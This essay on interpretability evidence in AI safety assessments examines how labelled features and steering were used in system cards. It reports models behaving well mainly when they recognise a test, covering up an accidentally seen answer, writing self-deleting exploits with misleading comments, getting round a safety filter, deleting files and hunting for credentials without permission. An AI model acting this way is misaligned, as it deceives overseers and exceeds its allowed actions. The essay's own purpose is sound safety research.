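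Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for dates could be real but useless for judging sentiment. The guarantee depends on approximating the features' activity with a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are mostly zero. The selected features predict the review's sentiment, but the model may not use them. The method is a sound way to avoid chance findings, but it doesn't answer the question in the title.

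*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifiability matters most to researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, though they may find these concerns too pessimistic. They have to show that the evidence supports only that algorithm. Identifiability also matters to researchers who care only about usefulness, because a benchmark without a null model can give a high score to a method that has found nothing. The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

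### What would settle the dispute

Some disagreements between explanations don't need to be settled, because the explanations make identical predictions. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities. Rival explanations of a network are a problem when they fit the results of every test so far but predict different results for a test that nobody has run.

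Researchers could deliberately look for tests that distinguish between rival explanations. Several teams would explain the same behaviour in the same language model without seeing one another's work, and at least one team would try to find rival explanations that pass the same checks. Each team would publish its program, the location of every variable and the map between them. The teams would then search for inputs and interventions on which the surviving explanations make different predictions, run those experiments, and repeat. Every round would include new wordings and networks with random weights.

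If the surviving explanations soon differed only in details such as a redundant connection, the sceptics would be wrong about that behaviour. But if explanations based on different algorithms kept surviving, no team could honestly present its own as the mechanism. A language model is too large to list every possible explanation, so even a single surviving explanation would have been compared only with the alternatives that people had proposed.

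## What interpretability findings can show in a safety assessment

AI developers release most major models with a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included tests from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. Later cards have included more, and people outside the company now cite the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, for example, mentions features for concealment and strategic manipulation.

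Outside readers can't inspect these models to check a finding, so they depend on how the developer words it. "A feature labelled *deception* was active" is a much weaker claim than "the model was being deceptive".

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using three levels of causal question taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

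- **Association:** does A tend to occur with B? For example, a model's activations might predict whether it will refuse a request.
- **Intervention:** does changing A change B on average? Replacing the activations might raise the rate of refusals.
- **Counterfactual:** would B have been different in this particular case if A had been different? A jailbreak might have failed if one activation had been higher.

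Researchers can test counterfactuals in a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with one thing changed, but they have to decide what else to hold fixed. Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning and then deletes a file. Researchers could suppress a feature only at the moment of deletion, keeping the original reasoning, or from the start, in which case the model would write different reasoning. The file might survive in one rerun and not in the other, so researchers need to specify which rerun they mean before they can say whether the feature caused the deletion.

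Reaching a higher level also doesn't rule out rival explanations. Even when adding a direction makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues would not say that the model represents refusal there without evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompt, is specific to refusal, and combines predictably with other interventions. They also point out that a label depends on the examples it is based on. If all the honest examples are more formal than the dishonest ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well.

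### Five claims about a labelled feature

In a safety assessment, a labelled feature can support claims of very different strength. The table uses evaluation awareness as the example.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The activations contain a representation of being tested | A probe or feature that separates tests from ordinary use on new examples with similar topics and formatting |
| 2. Changing it changes behaviour on the tested prompts | An intervention, control directions of the same size, and a check that the model still works properly |
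| 3. The label names its role | Tests on which rival labels predict different results, and evidence that it affects behaviour without steering |
| 4. The finding holds in new situations | The same tests on other prompts, tasks and versions of the model |
| 5. The feature's silence shows that the trait is absent | A measured recall on cases where the trait is present |

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for the first claim. Linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, and also classified existing safety tests as tests. These results alone don't show that the model uses the difference, or that the probes detected "being tested" rather than, say, an artificial writing style.

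### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave without this awareness, including any it didn't express.

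They trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model, from shortly after pretraining, with the final one. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. The same lists also included features for word fragments and for colons in computer data, so the researchers had to pick out the ones that seemed relevant. They chose four features, one labelled "fake or suspicious content" and the others for fiction, text that seems to come from a machine, and writing about AI safety and the rationalist movement associated with the website LessWrong.

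A language model had labelled most of the dictionary, but people wrote these four labels after looking at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes. The researchers then added six features they had found less systematically, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream".

They made four more vectors from pairs of prompts. One was

v = a("The following is a fictional scenario.") − a("The following is a real scenario.")

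where a(…) is the activation on the last token. To suppress a vector, they subtracted a multiple of it at every position in the text. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without damaging the model, and discarded garbled responses.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

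| Test | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | a few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced such mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were up to 1,000 responses without a misaligned action, so chance is a poor explanation for eight or nine misaligned actions in 100.

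This is good evidence for the second claim, at least on the honeypots. The control matched the SAE features in size, but Anthropic did not standardise the size of the four vectors made from prompts, so the comparison is less exact for those.

The researchers also looked for signs that the features affect behaviour without steering, which the third claim depends on. They drew ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often for the analysis to work. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features' natural activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, an effect Anthropic acknowledges is weak.

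Support for the fourth claim is mixed. The effect was smaller on research sabotage and absent on financial crimes. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some of the vectors increased misbehaviour more than suppressing random features did. When the model misbehaved, it was mostly going along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

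Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The perfect scores also reflect something else, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots with the most effective vector suppressed (9 per cent of the time) than Sonnet 4 did without any steering (about 11 per cent). But the 9 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It is too low if the steering left some of the awareness in place, and it could be too high if the vector represented something besides awareness.

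### What else the vectors might carry

Anthropic raises that second possibility itself. Suppose t is a direction for recognising tests, e is a perpendicular direction for ethical behaviour, and the researchers' vector is a mixture of the two, (t + e)/√2. Subtracting two units of this vector removes about 1.4 units of each direction. Misbehaviour might rise because the model has less of e, even if recognising tests does not affect its behaviour. Random features would appear harmless in this case too, because they contain little of either direction.

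Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, and nothing in the features' activating texts or promoted tokens suggests ethics. But that kind of evidence is often a poor guide to a feature's effect. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake". Several of the honeypots involve fraud, so suppressing this feature might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to being tested. In one transcript, however, the model with the feature suppressed used data marked "do not use" while writing that doing so violated policy, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

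A similar objection came up in an online discussion of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Hua, a researcher who works on steering of this kind, noted that steering again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. He suggested steering at several layers until the model stopped mentioning tests, which would make him more confident that unspoken awareness had gone too. A commenter replied that such steering may act on several things, including the model's willingness to say anything controversial and its awareness of what influences its decisions. The mentions could then disappear while awareness of being tested still affected behaviour. Hua answered that spoken and unspoken awareness should fall together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model mentioning a test. This is plausible, but nobody in the exchange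 had measured it.

Researchers can test steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua et al., in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. They made their steering vector from the model as it was before this training. Steering with it made the model write code during evaluations as it would in deployment, which revealed the known difference between the two settings. But type hints have no moral significance, so the experiment can't show whether a vector like this also weakens ethical behaviour.

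Better prompt pairs would help with that. Another participant in the discussion proposed starting from real user requests and writing a simulated version of each that is as similar as possible. Both prompts in a pair would then share the same topic and temptation, so the difference between them would more closely reflect whether the prompt is a test. Hua suspected that the open models of the time could not yet tell the two prompts in such a pair apart.

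### "Strategic manipulation" in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a different use of features, monitoring a model during training. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting texts for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. The researchers also added features that had stood out in earlier transcripts.

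They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activity reached the top 1 per cent of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an uninteresting explanation, such as a model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored.

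This is a reasonable way to find transcripts worth reading, but it can't show how reliable the labels are. Suppose the monitor used 50 independent features unrelated to misbehaviour, each set off by 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts. About 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts would still set off at least one feature by chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The later steps then select the transcripts with worrying behaviour, so the published examples will show ominous labels alongside that behaviour whether or not the features are related to it. Testing the label would require knowing how often the feature is active in harmless file searches.

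The same feature was active when an earlier version of the model covered up a mistake. The model had accidentally seen the answer to its task, and it widened the margin of error around its own answer to avoid looking suspicious. It wrote this reasoning out, so the transcript already showed what the feature seemed to show. In another case, the model wrote an exploit that deleted itself after running, and it gave an innocent reason for this in a comment. Here the feature's label adds information because it contradicts the comment. But a feature for self-deleting code in general would also have been active. Checking whether the feature is active on ordinary clean-up scripts would help to distinguish these two interpretations.

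Anthropic's wording is more careful in some of these cases than in others. When the model tried to get round a safety filter, features for evasion and secrecy were active, and Anthropic concluded that these tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. In another episode, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, and Anthropic writes that the model represented the restriction it was ignoring "as morally wrong". Anthropic bases both conclusions mainly on which features were active, but treats the label as established only in the second.

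Some of the other findings have causal support. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue them while being steered. Vectors for positive emotions like "peaceful" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. Few people would have predicted this from the label. Vectors for negative emotions and for careful personalities made destructive actions less likely. Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern, with more of the positive emotions and less of the others before destructive actions than before harmless ones. The agreement between the two tests makes this one of the card's stronger results.

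A feature's label can be misleading about the direction of the feature's effect. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched another program's memory for login credentials. Subtracting the feature made the search less likely, and the model worked on its task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also made the search less likely, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, while stronger amplification led mostly to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative attitude towards it. Monitoring this feature for high values is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will misbehave or refuse.

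The researchers also repeated the experiment on evaluation awareness with a better control. Besides vectors for awareness of being tested, they made vectors from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These control for how the vectors were made as well as for their size, but they still don't rule out that the awareness vectors also represent ethical concepts. Suppressing the awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, and had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

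These findings concern earlier versions of Mythos Preview, not necessarily the one that Anthropic released. This matters for the fourth claim because the researchers found that a feature's causal effect often changed during training, so they would need to repeat a steering result from one version on the next.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. The earlier card for Mythos Preview described "some degree of awareness" and said there was no clear evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong during the credential search. "Aware" in this sense is a claim about the role a representation plays, so it needs more evidence than that features with suitable labels were active at the time.

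### Deception features and reports of experience

Berg and colleagues (2025) found that a language model became more likely to report having experiences when they suppressed features labelled as deception. The conclusion that the model normally lies when it denies having experiences would depend on that label being accurate.

That conclusion relies on the third claim. The features might instead help the model play a role or repeat denials it learned in training, or suppressing them might just make the model say yes more often. Questions with known answers can help distinguish these explanations. If the features represent deception, suppressing them should make the model more truthful in general, and it should still deny having eaten breakfast. If it also starts to claim that it ate breakfast, the features have more to do with agreement than with honesty. If it becomes more likely to say many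 kinds of things that its training discouraged, the label should refer to that training.

Even a correct feature label would show only that the model's reports match what it represents as true about itself, and the model could be wrong. Language models learn from text by people who constantly describe their experiences, so a model could have learned the belief that it has experiences along with the words for describing them.

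### When a feature stays silent

Anthropic reports that its comparison of the early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 found no features for deception or secrecy, but that this doesn't rule out strategic deception. The method selected features whose activity had changed, so it would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in both versions, as well as any form of deception for which the SAE had no feature.

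How reassuring silence is depends on the feature's recall. Suppose that, before looking inside a model, an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is deceptive on a set of tests. A monitor raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest models and catches 40 per cent of deceptive ones. If it stays silent, the chance of deception is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.066

or about 7 per cent, so the assessor has learned very little. If the monitor caught 95 per cent of deceptive models, its silence would lower the figure to about 0.6 per cent.

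Researchers can't measure this recall on models whose honesty is in question, but they can deliberately train the trait into a model and count how often the monitor finds it, ideally with several versions of the trait and several training methods. A planted trait may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so this test probably overestimates the monitor's recall. Without such an estimate, a monitor's failure to detect the trait shouldn't count for much against observed bad behaviour. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

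### What a report should state

Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5 per cent were worded in a way that could suggest a higher level of Pearl's causal hierarchy than the method reached. In typical cases, researchers used a probe and claimed that a model "encodes" something, or ran a patching experiment and claimed to have found "the" circuit.

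The figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main judgements with some human checking, and the judgements didn't take account of hedges such as "may". When seven models judged the same claims independently, their agreement about the level of the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Treating some common phrases as harmless conventions lowered the figure to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes language and doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

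They also offer a checklist for researchers to state what they measured, the level of their method, the level of their claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried and the limits of the result. The vocabulary is still unsettled, even in the checklist. It treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, while the instructions for the pilot study put "encodes" at the highest level. The two also classify interchange interventions differently, one as interventional evidence and the other as counterfactual. It is safer to describe the experiment than to rely on a verb such as "encodes".

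For a labelled feature in a system card, a reader needs at least the following:

- **How the researchers chose the feature.** This includes how many candidates they considered, and whether they chose it before or after seeing its effect.
- **Who or what wrote the label, and from what evidence.** A label based on activating text needs a separate test before it can support a claim about behaviour, as OpenAI's "provocative" feature showed.
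- **Which controls they ran.** Random directions show whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Only directions for rival meanings can show whether the label is right.
- **Which prompts and which version of the model they used.** The report should also say whether the prompts resemble the training data, and give the results for tests on which nothing happened.
- **How strongly they steered, and how they chose the strength.** Results at several strengths would reveal reversals like that of the "unsafe and risky code" feature.
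- **How often the feature misses the trait.** If nobody has measured this, the report shouldn't treat silence as reassurance.

Under these rules, the main result for Sonnet 4.5 might read: "We suppressed 14 vectors that we associate with fiction, fakery and testing, which we chose partly by hand. On 100 honeypots similar to the training data, the rate of misaligned actions was 0 per cent without suppression and between 0 and 9 per cent with it, depending on the vector. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. Suppressing the vectors changed nothing on a test about financial crimes. We have not ruled out that the vectors also affect how the model responds to wrongdoing." This is longer than "the model behaves well partly because it knows it is being tested", but it shows readers which further experiment would change the conclusion.
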